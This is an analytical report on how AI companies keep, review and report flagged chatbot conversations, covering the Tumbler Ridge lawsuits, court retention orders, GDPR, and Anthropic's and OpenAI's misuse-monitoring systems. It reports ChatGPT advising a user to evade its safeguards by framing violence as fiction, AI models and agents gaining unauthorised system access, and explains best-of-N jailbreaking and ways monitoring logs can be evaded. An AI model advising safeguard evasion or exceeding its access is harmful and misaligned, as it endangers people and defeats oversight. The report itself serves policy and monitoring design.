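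On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

OpenAI had considered alerting the police in 2025, according to The Associated Press (2026). In a letter to the Canadian government quoted by IBTimes UK, the company said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Newsday.

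The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's reviewers disagreed with the decision. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. Courthouse News reports the claimed number of employees as about a dozen. Lawsuits filed in September allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations played no part and that it was "absolutely false" that the team's head was involved.

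The chat logs show what Van Rootselaar wrote and how ChatGPT answered, but settling this dispute also requires knowing who at OpenAI read the chats, what they recommended and who made the final decision. Without a record of that review, a court has to reconstruct the decision from e-mails and the memories of people whose employer is being sued.

By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including suits by the provincial government and the local school district. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the newer lawsuits on OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On November 18 the company asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all the lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

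One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case holding that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it leaves open whether a company whose staff have read a threat should have a duty of its own.

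OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called a "blanket" request to seal them particularly inappropriate because the media had already reported on many of the conversations. She held back the passages with tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons, and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those passages.

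The judge treated parts of the same record differently, so the public can learn how a chatbot responded to someone describing violence without also getting the instructions. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor are a central issue in the lawsuits.

### Keeping a record and acting on it

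OpenAI's system flagged Van Rootselaar eight months before the attack. Any records the company kept from that review could help investigators afterwards, but keeping them, for however long, could not protect anyone. The factors that mattered were the company's decision not to call the police and its failure to notice the second account.

The second account does give a reason to keep some data, because a company can't stop a banned person from coming back without a record that helps it recognise them, such as a phone number or payment details. In one lawsuit, a family is asking the court to make OpenAI ban users whose accounts it has closed for violent misuse, according to Newsday. OpenAI would not necessarily need the old conversations to enforce such a ban, so it could keep enforcing it long after deleting them. A determined user could still sign up with someone else's details.

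Deciding when to call the police is harder, because a rule strict enough to catch every attacker would also report many harmless people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would flag about 10,090 people. Fewer than 1% of them would be planning an attack. Human reviewers could dismiss many of the mistakes, but they would have to judge from the text alone.

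*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, objects that a company with a legal duty to report threats would lack information that health professionals use to assess them, such as a person's history and access to weapons. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the conversations. A company facing penalties for failing to report would also have a strong reason to report too much. Police could then receive many useless reports, as they have with the child abuse reports that American companies send to NCMEC.

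The same facts can also support reporting, because the police had the context, OpenAI had the threats, and neither could combine the two without a report. The RCMP could have compared a report with their own files, so they would not have needed to trust OpenAI's judgment about how dangerous she was. This is a good argument for reporting the few cases that trained reviewers find credible, but it gives little support to a rule that would send every flag to the police.

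Reviewers also have to deal with fiction. In September 2026 Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A classifier that ignored anything labelled as fiction would be easy to evade, but one that checks fiction will flag novelists' drafts, which could then stay on file for two years under rules like Anthropic's.

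Self-harm calls for a different response. According to Analytics Insight, OpenAI has said it may tell the police about an imminent threat to other people but does not refer conversations about self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy. An unexpected visit from armed officers could also endanger someone in a crisis. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI could have interrupted the conversation or tried to involve a parent without keeping the messages for long.

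### Laws proposed since the shooting

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new rules for social media, chatbots and other online services, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). Chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill would also establish crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The bill's effect depends on details still to be worked out, such as when a protocol would require a call to the police.

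Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, told paNOW that Canada had considered a duty to report to the police in 2021 and dropped it after significant pushback. She doubts that the police could handle reports of every suspicion, but she supports including AI platforms in the legislation. She told The Logic that the government would have to define the reporting threshold very narrowly.

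US law does not generally require chatbot companies to report violent threats. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. A reporting law alone would not fix this, because the company would still decide which conversations met the threshold for reporting. Outsiders could check those decisions only if the company also had to keep the conversations it decided not to report.

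### The New York Times order

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Users' conversations could contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced the publishers' articles, but OpenAI normally erases conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to stop erasing them.

The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). It also covered developers who use OpenAI's models through its API without a zero data retention agreement, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It included temporary chats, according to VentureBeat. Most of the people affected had no part in the lawsuit and had presumably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article.

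OpenAI called the demand "vastly overbroad" and said it conflicted with the company's privacy promises. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, wrote that the plaintiffs were speculating that they might find something useful. The company asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. Meanwhile, it kept the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

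OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after more than four months. But OpenAI continued to hold limited data from April to September because the Times still wanted it. It was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In its October update, OpenAI said it would not give the stored data to the Times or the court "at this time".

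The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations, and in November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, so it did not include the chats that OpenAI had been forced to save in 2025. Removing names helps protect users' privacy, but a conversation about a rare illness or a dispute at a small company may still identify someone.

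This episode is the strongest argument against keeping conversations. Users had deleted their conversations because OpenAI told them deletion was permanent, but its dispute with another company suspended that promise for all of them. A firmer promise would not have prevented this, because the court could reach any customer's data unless OpenAI had never stored it.

The order is a weaker argument against keeping only flagged chats. It covered nearly everything that ordinary users wrote, whether or not a classifier had flagged it, so it harmed privacy far more than a small store of flagged conversations would. It also did not improve safety, because OpenAI could not use the saved chats for any other purpose. But plaintiffs could make the same kind of demand for a store of flagged chats. More plaintiffs could now do so, including the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026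 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### What European privacy law allows

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no fixed time limit, so a company that keeps a flagged chat for two years must be able to explain why one year would not be enough.

Users also have a right to erasure, which lets them demand deletion when the company no longer needs the data, or when they object to its use and the company has no overriding reason to continue. Exceptions include data that a company needs for legal claims or to comply with a legal duty. The legal duty must arise under EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. OpenAI could have argued that it needed the chats for a legal claim. Lightcap addressed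 whether the New York Times order violated the GDPR but did not answer yes or no. He wrote that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law, and was challenging the demand because it did not match the company's privacy standards.

Google bases its safety reviews on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests, which a company has to weigh against the user's rights. Its notice for European users lists "reviewing suspicious activity and interactions flagged as problematic" among these interests. This interest is a strong reason to keep a conversation in which someone threatens a named person, but a much weaker one if a reviewer has read the chat and found that the threat is part of a scene from a novel.

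Most flagged chats have probably not been read by a person, so the company can't tell whether it has a good reason to keep a particular one. Reviewing flags quickly would let it delete chats flagged by mistake early, but someone would have to read more private conversations. The company could keep a small sample of the mistakenly flagged chats for audits, with identifying details removed.

Conversations about self-harm can count as health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. A company can't justify using such data by legitimate interest alone and would need another ground, such as the user's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A chat history like Adam Raine's would almost certainly count as health data in Europe, so a two-year rule could be hardest to defend for the people at greatest risk.

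### Self-censorship, theft and police demands

Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone they know. If they believe the company may keep what they write and show it to strangers, some will stop, including people who would have received good advice. According to Analytics Insight, Altman has warned users against treating ChatGPT as a therapist or lawyer because their conversations with it lack the legal protection that conversations with those professionals have. During the New York Times dispute, he proposed an "AI privilege" that would make conversations with AI confidential, like those with a doctor.

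A full privilege would have made accountability harder in both the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases if companies could use it to withhold logs. It would work better if it belonged to the user, or to the family after the user's death, because the Raines could then have waived it. Even a doctor's duty of confidentiality has exceptions for serious threats, so the question of where to set the threshold would remain.

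Flagged chats are the most likely to be embarrassing or incriminating, so separating them from the rest helps thieves, as it does with training data. Two years of flagged chats linked to names would be far more useful to a blackmailer than a random sample of conversations. Keeping account details in a separate system would make theft of the text less dangerous, while still allowing the company to reconnect the two when a court requires it.

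The police can also demand what a company has kept. Google says in its notice that it will process chats to comply with an enforceable government request. In a country where criticism of the government or homosexuality is a crime, a store of flagged conversations could help the police find people who have harmed nobody.

Corley's December ruling adds some uncertainty in the United States about whether the Stored Communications Act, the law that kept The Gambia from obtaining private messages, covers chatbots. OpenAI had cited the Act, but Corley found that the company had not shown that it applied to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the Act never covers chatbots, but if other courts did, it would no longer stop an AI company from voluntarily giving a user's conversations to a government or a private company. Facebook warned of a similar danger in the Myanmar case for people whose accounts it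 had closed.

She also rejected OpenAI's arguments about Canadian privacy law, partly because more than a month had passed without anyone in British Columbia asserting a privacy interest. The user was dead and the province wanted the logs released. A living user flagged by mistake would have a much stronger claim, but could make it only if they knew the company still had the conversation.

### Whether a user can learn of a flag and contest it

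Users may never learn that a conversation was flagged unless the company closes their account. The retention rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not mention telling users that a classifier has flagged a chat or that the company will keep a copy beyond the usual 30 days. When a user deletes a flagged conversation, it disappears from their history like any other.

Users who ask how long flagged prompts are kept may not get a specific answer. In *Data retention policy in chatgpt*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quoted the company's policy on keeping data for safety and legal reasons and asked how long flagged prompts stay on file after someone deletes their account. The reply was that there is no fixed period, and that it depends on why OpenAI needs the data, how sensitive it is, the potential risks and the law. Sunny12 then asked which of their own prompts fell into this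 category, and the thread ends with that question.

Europeans have a better chance, because the GDPR entitles them to a copy of the data a company holds about them. A classifier's score for someone's conversation is probably personal data, so a company should usually have to disclose it on request. It could withhold some details to protect other people's rights or its trade secrets. Users can also demand that a company correct inaccurate data, though the company may argue that a score accurately records what its classifier calculated, even if the classifier was wrong. The EU's complaint system for platforms may not cover ChatGPT.

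Companies have one good reason for secrecy. Immediate notice of every flag would help attackers find wording the classifier misses, and could warn a suspect before the police act. That reason mostly disappears once the company closes an account, because the user then knows anyway. Van Rootselaar, for example, responded to her ban by opening another account. The reason also doesn't apply to users whom a reviewer has cleared. The company could send them a notice and a deletion date without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

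Under Anthropic's retention limits, a user who learned of a flag in the fourth year and wanted to contest it could find that the company still had the score but had deleted the conversation that would clear them. Deleting the score along with the conversation would solve this. A company that needs the scores for long-term statistics could instead unlink them from the account when it deletes the conversation.

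## Who holds flagged data when businesses use the strongest AI models

Large business customers can negotiate an AI company's retention rules, while ordinary chatbot users have to accept them or go elsewhere. Businesses with sensitive data often want zero data retention, meaning the AI company keeps none of their prompts and answers. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced systems that store the material with the customer instead.

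### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, Anthropic began keeping every prompt and answer from its most capable models for 30 days, on every cloud platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. These models included Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, although Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Nothing changed for older models or for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept. A business with zero data retention could turn on storage for one workspace, a separate area of its account, without changing the others.

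Under zero data retention, each request was discarded after Anthropic's classifiers checked it, so they could check each one only by itself. The company argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker resubmits the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes until a version gets through. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of getting past the safeguards, 500 attempts have a 92% chance (1 − 0.995^500) of succeeding at least once.

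Larger operations have the same feature. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login credentials between sessions. OpenAI makes the same argument for looking at requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example in which each request looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest a cyberattack.

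Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how many attacks this wider view catches that single checks would miss, so it is hard to weigh the benefit against the drawbacks of storing every customer's work. The window is also short enough that if an attacker spread the work evenly over three months, only about a third of it would be in storage at any time.

The June version of the rule put several restrictions on the stored data:

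- Anthropic employees could read a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing.
- Only a small set of approved reviewers could do this, using software that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything.
- A tamper-proof log recorded every access, and reviewers could not alter or suppress it.
- The data disappeared automatically after 30 days, unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

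This was close to a sealed archive. Eligible customers could also hold the encryption keys and get their own logs of who had looked at their data.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version of the rule, has looser wording. It no longer mentions the ban on exporting and copying, and it drops the word "serious", allowing human review after a flag for "potential harm". A flag is now enough to keep data beyond 30 days, whereas the June version required a safety investigation. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a two-year limit for flagged material.

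Customers can no longer rely on the missing sentence, though its absence does not prove that reviewers can now copy files. The change to the deletion rule probably matters more. Somebody normally has to decide to open an investigation, but software raises flags automatically, so a classifier's mistake could keep harmless business records in storage for two years.

### Why regulated companies objected

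The GDPR does not forbid storing personal data for 30 days if a company has a good enough reason, and detecting serious crime could be one. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the legal problem when it says that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

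The practical objections in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* are more convincing. A business that lets a new supplier hold its data has to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Many businesses also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, inside information or reports on a drug's safety, and those rules would not normally let an Anthropic reviewer see this material.

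The New York Times lawsuit gave customers another good reason to worry. The 2025 order that made OpenAI save conversations did not cover developers with zero data retention, so they were unaffected by a dispute they had no part in. If a court made a similar order against Anthropic, the 30-day rule would leave its business customers exposed to it.

According to Anthropic, customers mainly objected to the company holding and reading the records, not to monitoring itself. They already monitor their own staff for misconduct and wanted help doing the same for AI agents.

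### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies and reported that OpenAI was already testing the system with early customers. A phased launch began on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for business customers. It works roughly as follows:

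1. A classifier refers a suspicious interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects one that may be harmless.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it earlier.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to where the record is, but no copy of the record.
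4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, and uses this to decide whether to take action against the account.
6. The customer investigates with its own records. To appeal, it can choose to share the relevant content with OpenAI.

The customer can also add its own encryption key, and then OpenAI cannot open the record with its key alone. In a second version, the records stay on OpenAI's servers but the customer controls the keys.

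The sampling in the first step could help measure what the classifier misses. But the sample is spread across many customers' storage accounts, and OpenAI's staff can't read any of it. A customer could check its own share for mistakes, but nobody could combine the results unless customers agreed to report them.

Storing only referred and sampled interactions also protects privacy better than storing everything, but it probably makes some attacks easier to miss. If the first steps of an attack look innocent and aren't sampled, there may be no record of them to connect with the later steps.

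The appeal process is hardest on the customers with the most sensitive data. A software company can show OpenAI the code that triggered an alert. A law firm may be unable to show a client's privileged documents to anyone, so it would have to argue its case without the evidence. Unless the customer shares the content, OpenAI has to decide whether to act using only a category and a severity rating, and it can't re-examine the content as Meta did with the Al-Shifa video. Even a customer that shares content can leave out the worst parts.

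### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

According to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026), Reuters reported the day after OpenAI's preview that Anthropic was planning to let business customers hold the required data themselves. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Scott DePasquale, who runs the center, said eight members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

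The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the access log. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert and decides what to do. According to Pogorelec, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," Wells Fargo said in a statement that Anthropic published.

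Anthropic still thinks a person should review flags to confirm real misuse and dismiss false positives, but it now accepts that the reviewer can work for the customer. This may well make reviews more accurate. A drug company's employee can quickly find out whether a question about a toxin belongs to one of the company's projects, whereas an outsider would have to ask.

The announcement describes flags going straight to the customer and mentions no signal to Anthropic. This differs in an important way from OpenAI's design, where OpenAI at least learns that something has happened. Both companies can still use classifiers that check each request separately, so a plainly dangerous request may be blocked no matter who stores the records.

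Anthropic does not charge for the system, but cloud providers bill customers for storing the data and for each time the software reads it. Businesses have to choose customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately. According to Anthropic, a customer that turns off human review by Anthropic's staff can't submit new batch processing jobs or run sessions on Anthropic's managed agent service.

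*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system was in public beta by November 24. Amazon runs the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock, Google runs it on its own version of the service, and the data stays in each company's environment. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come.

Before the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers full zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It had justified the 30-day rule by arguing that the most sophisticated misuse can't be detected without stored data, so it temporarily accepted weaker detection for these customers. It may have judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk, but it also had a commercial reason not to make them wait.

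### The three designs compared

The table shows OpenAI's system with storage held by the customer, and Anthropic's newer system with all its privacy options turned on.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Customer | Customer |
| Who can read flagged content | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
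| What the AI company learns | The full content, if a reviewer opens it | Type of activity and severity | No signal mentioned in the announcement |
| Duration | 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | 30 days for referred or sampled records | Set by the customer's own retention policy |
| Appeal | Anthropic can reread the conversation | Customer can share content with OpenAI | Customer's staff can dismiss a false positive themselves |
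| Value to an outside investigator | High, if Anthropic cooperates or a court orders it to | Low without the customer; OpenAI has an index and the alert details | Low without the customer |

The Stack reported in September that, under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers would store the data according to their own retention policies. Anthropic's documentation still lists 30 days of retention as a requirement for the models, so customers probably can't choose a much shorter period.

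### Checking that only software reads the data

Customers have to take much of this on trust. The technical details of OpenAI's system were not public when the company previewed it in August. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its data rules now refer readers to an appendix of that paper. Anthropic's June rule linked to a white paper on the threats to the stored data and the controls that protect it, but the later version of the rule omits the link.

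One technical solution is remote attestation, in which a computer produces cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Customers could check that proof before letting the program read their records. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

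Safety classifiers need frequent updates as attackers change their methods, but each update changes the program, so the customer's earlier check no longer applies. Attestation also can't establish that a classifier is accurate. It could prove that no employee read a bank's documents even if the classifier wrongly flagged half of them.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Both newer systems work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a company's stolen login to plan attacks, the company's security team wants to know and has good reason to keep the evidence. The systems should also work against most dishonest employees, unless they work on the security team.

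Customer-controlled records work much less well when the customer is responsible for the harm. Suppose a company's AI agent exploits a software flaw and breaks into a supplier's database. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is designed to detect this kind of behaviour, but the alert goes to the company whose agent did it, which also controls the records. The supplier gets no alert, and if it discovers the break-in six weeks later, a 30-day copy may already have expired without anyone breaking a retention rule.

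In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. That duty is hard to enforce when nobody outside the company knows the evidence exists.

A malicious customer could delete the files or make them unreadable by destroying the encryption keys. An investigator could demand the files from the cloud provider, but might receive only encrypted data. Asking the customer for the key would reveal the investigation. Under Anthropic's original rule, an investigator could have asked Anthropic for the data without the customer's help.

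OpenAI handles this problem better. Since it receives the type and severity of an alert, it can restrict an account without the customer's consent. Its index might also help it notice that a record is missing, though not find out what the record contained. Its data rules also include Safety Retention, which lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It can then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it.

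OpenAI has to give the customer written notice before keeping its content. An honest company whose agents had behaved strangely would probably carry on, letting OpenAI's staff see what was going wrong, while a criminal would probably stop or move to another provider. The rules describe keeping content from use of the affected models and do not mention any power to take older records from the customer's storage.

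Anthropic relies more on choosing which customers to trust. Only eligible organisations can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's access programme for cybersecurity work generally requires data retention so that the company can monitor misuse. However, organisations already exempt from retention on its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention, even though cybersecurity is one of the areas where misuse could do the most damage.

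It is also unclear whether Anthropic keeps a copy of flagged data under the new system. Its documentation says that it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years "even with" a zero data retention arrangement. If this covers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic could hold the records an investigator would want. But Pogorelec reports that, according to the company, neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. Customers would be wise to settle this in their contracts.

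Professional criminals are probably a smaller part of the problem than they seem. They would need approval as a business customer to use either system, and an ordinary account or a stolen login would be easier to get. OpenAI keeps logs of ordinary API use for up to 30 days by default. A more likely problem is a legitimate company that finds something embarrassing or expensive in its own records and doesn't want to share it.

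The same difficulty would affect independent reviews of AI incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR could ask Anthropic for the records because the cases happened during Anthropic's own tests. If a customer's agent gained such access under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, METR would have to ask the customer for them.

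Customer storage has a clear legal advantage, because a court could not repeat the New York Times order against these customers with a single instruction to the AI company. A plaintiff would have to go to each customer and explain why its records mattered. But each customer now holds records that it might not have kept under the older arrangement, and its own opponents in court could ask for them.

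### Whether "zero data retention" is a fair name

The term "zero data retention" (ZDR) now covers two arrangements. Under the older one, which Anthropic calls "Legacy ZDR", the company stores no prompts or answers after returning a response. Under the newer one, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic, according to its documentation. Popular AI had already pointed out in August that whether a mandatory copy exists is a separate question from where it is kept.

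The name "zero retention" is reasonably fair to the business that signs the contract, because its security team wanted to keep the data away from the AI company and the new systems are designed to do that. But Convective warns that many compliance teams would not expect "zero retention" to leave them with up to 30 days of encrypted conversations, which their own access controls and retention policies must then cover.

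The name "zero data retention" is misleading for the people whose information is in those conversations. If a hospital employee pastes a patient's notes into a prompt, the patient might reasonably take the name to mean that no copy remains. Under the new systems, a copy may stay for a month in the hospital's cloud account, where an employee could misuse it or a court could demand it. "Customer-held storage" would be a more accurate name.

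The older arrangement had exceptions, such as OpenAI's retention of images flagged as possible child abuse material, but it did not require customers to keep a copy of their ordinary work. OpenAI still lists zero data retention without Private Safety Processing as an option, although it reserves the right to withdraw models from it for specific customers. Anthropic makes the older arrangement available for its strongest models only to organisations it has expressly authorised.

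## How a sealed archive could be designed for AI safety filters

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for business customers leave flagged conversations under the control of either the AI company or its customer. A sealed archive could stop either one from opening, changing or deleting records on its own. No AI company appears to run a complete archive of this kind, but most of its parts are already used elsewhere.

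### One flagged conversation, from flag to deletion

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to make a kidnapping scene more convincing, and the company's safety classifier flags the conversation. A complete archive design would take the conversation through nine steps.

1. Withdrawal from use. The company stops using the conversation for training or product research. E-mail services already hold suspect messages in a similar way.
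2. Log entry. Software adds a hash of the conversation and the time to a log that outsiders can check. Website security certificates already go into such logs, but for AI filters this is only a proposal.
3. Encryption. The archive encrypts the conversation, and no single organisation holds the key. Companies already encrypt stored data. Splitting control of a key is established practice for the internet's address system, but not for flagged content.
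4. Risk class. The archive puts the conversation in a class with its own retention period. Some companies already have different periods for different material, though a full set of classes is a proposal.
5. Notice. The company tells the novelist about the flag and the deletion date. EU law already requires platforms to explain why they removed or restricted a post, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes. Routine notice of flagged chats is a proposal.
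6. Appeal. The novelist explains that the scene is fiction, and someone who was not involved in the first decision reads it. Platforms already hear appeals against removals, but an appeal against a flag alone would be new.
7. Request for access. An outside body decides whether a researcher or investigator has a good reason to see the material. In December 2025, Meta (2025) announced that a separate data centre, CASD, would review researchers' proposals to use its library of public posts. No such body reviews requests for flagged chats.
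8. Deletion. The archive destroys the conversation and its key when the period ends. Companies already delete data on a schedule.
9. Record of the deletion. The archive logs the date and the reason, so that outsiders can check whether it followed its own rules. This too is a proposal.

### How a hash tree exposes changes

The log in the second step is useful only if the company can't quietly rewrite it. A hash tree prevents this by combining the hashes of all the entries into one short code, called the root. With four entries, it looks like this:

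```
            root
          /      \
        AB        CD
       /  \      /  \
      A    B    C    D
      |    |    |    |
      1    2    3    4
```

A is the hash of entry 1, B is the hash of entry 2, and so on. Software joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with C and D, then hashes AB and CD together to get the root. Suppose the novelist's conversation is entry 3. If the company later alters the date in that entry, C changes, and so do CD and the root. Anyone who saved the original root, which is typically 32 bytes long, can tell that someone has changed the log.

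The novelist can also check that entry 3 is in the log without seeing the other entries. The company supplies D and AB. The novelist hashes entry 3 to get C, combines it with D to get CD, and combines that with AB. If the result matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log. With 59,450 entries, the check needs at most 16 hashes from the company, because 59,450 is less than 2^16 (65,536). A log of 80 million events requires only 3 KB of proof, according to *Right to History* (2026).

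Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes how this works for website certificates, including how to add entries. When a log grows from four entries to seven, the old root becomes one branch of the new tree. The company can then prove that the first four entries are unchanged by supplying only the hash of the other branch.

Even a hash can reveal a short message, because someone could hash likely messages and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each message before hashing it prevents this. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, also uses hashes so that a log doesn't have to store personal data in bulk. It recommends timestamps from an officially qualified service, which would give the log a legal presumption of integrity in the EU.

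*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested how well such logs expose tampering by editing, deleting or reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. A simple chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before, exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a hash tree exposed every change.

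The tree alone does not expose a company that keeps two complete logs and shows different ones to different people. Each log is consistent, so people can detect the fraud only by comparing roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues solved this by publishing the roots on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, instead has outside parties check the log and add their own signatures. That would suit a sealed archive better, since it already needs independent organisations to hold its keys.

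### Why the log cannot prove that every flag is in it

A hash tree protects only what someone has entered. If a classifier flags 65,000 conversations and the company enters only 59,450 of them, the log will still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" of their system.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a partial solution. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and was prompted by an incident in January 2026 in which the chatbot Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider said moderation was working. Under the proposal, the system logs a hash of every request before any safety check begins, and later logs whether it refused the request, answered it, or failed because of an error. The number of logged requests must equal the number of logged outcomes, so a company that logs a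 request and hides the result leaves a visible gap. However, the numbers still match if the company never logs the request.

Signed receipts would make it riskier for the company to omit conversations from the log. The company could give users a receipt for every conversation, flagged or not, so that receipts wouldn't reveal to attackers which conversations had been flagged. A user whose conversation was missing from the log could then prove it. The company should send the receipt only after saving the entry securely. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this step for records of AI policy decisions.

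Remote attestation could also prove that the company ran an unmodified version of the logging software. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work but warn that an attacker might steal the hardware's signing key or bypass the attestation.

Finally, auditors could send test conversations that the classifier is known to flag. If they sent 400 and all of them appeared in the log, the auditors could be 95% confident that the company was omitting fewer than 0.75% of flagged conversations. This works only if the company can't recognise the tests.

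### Splitting the key among five holders

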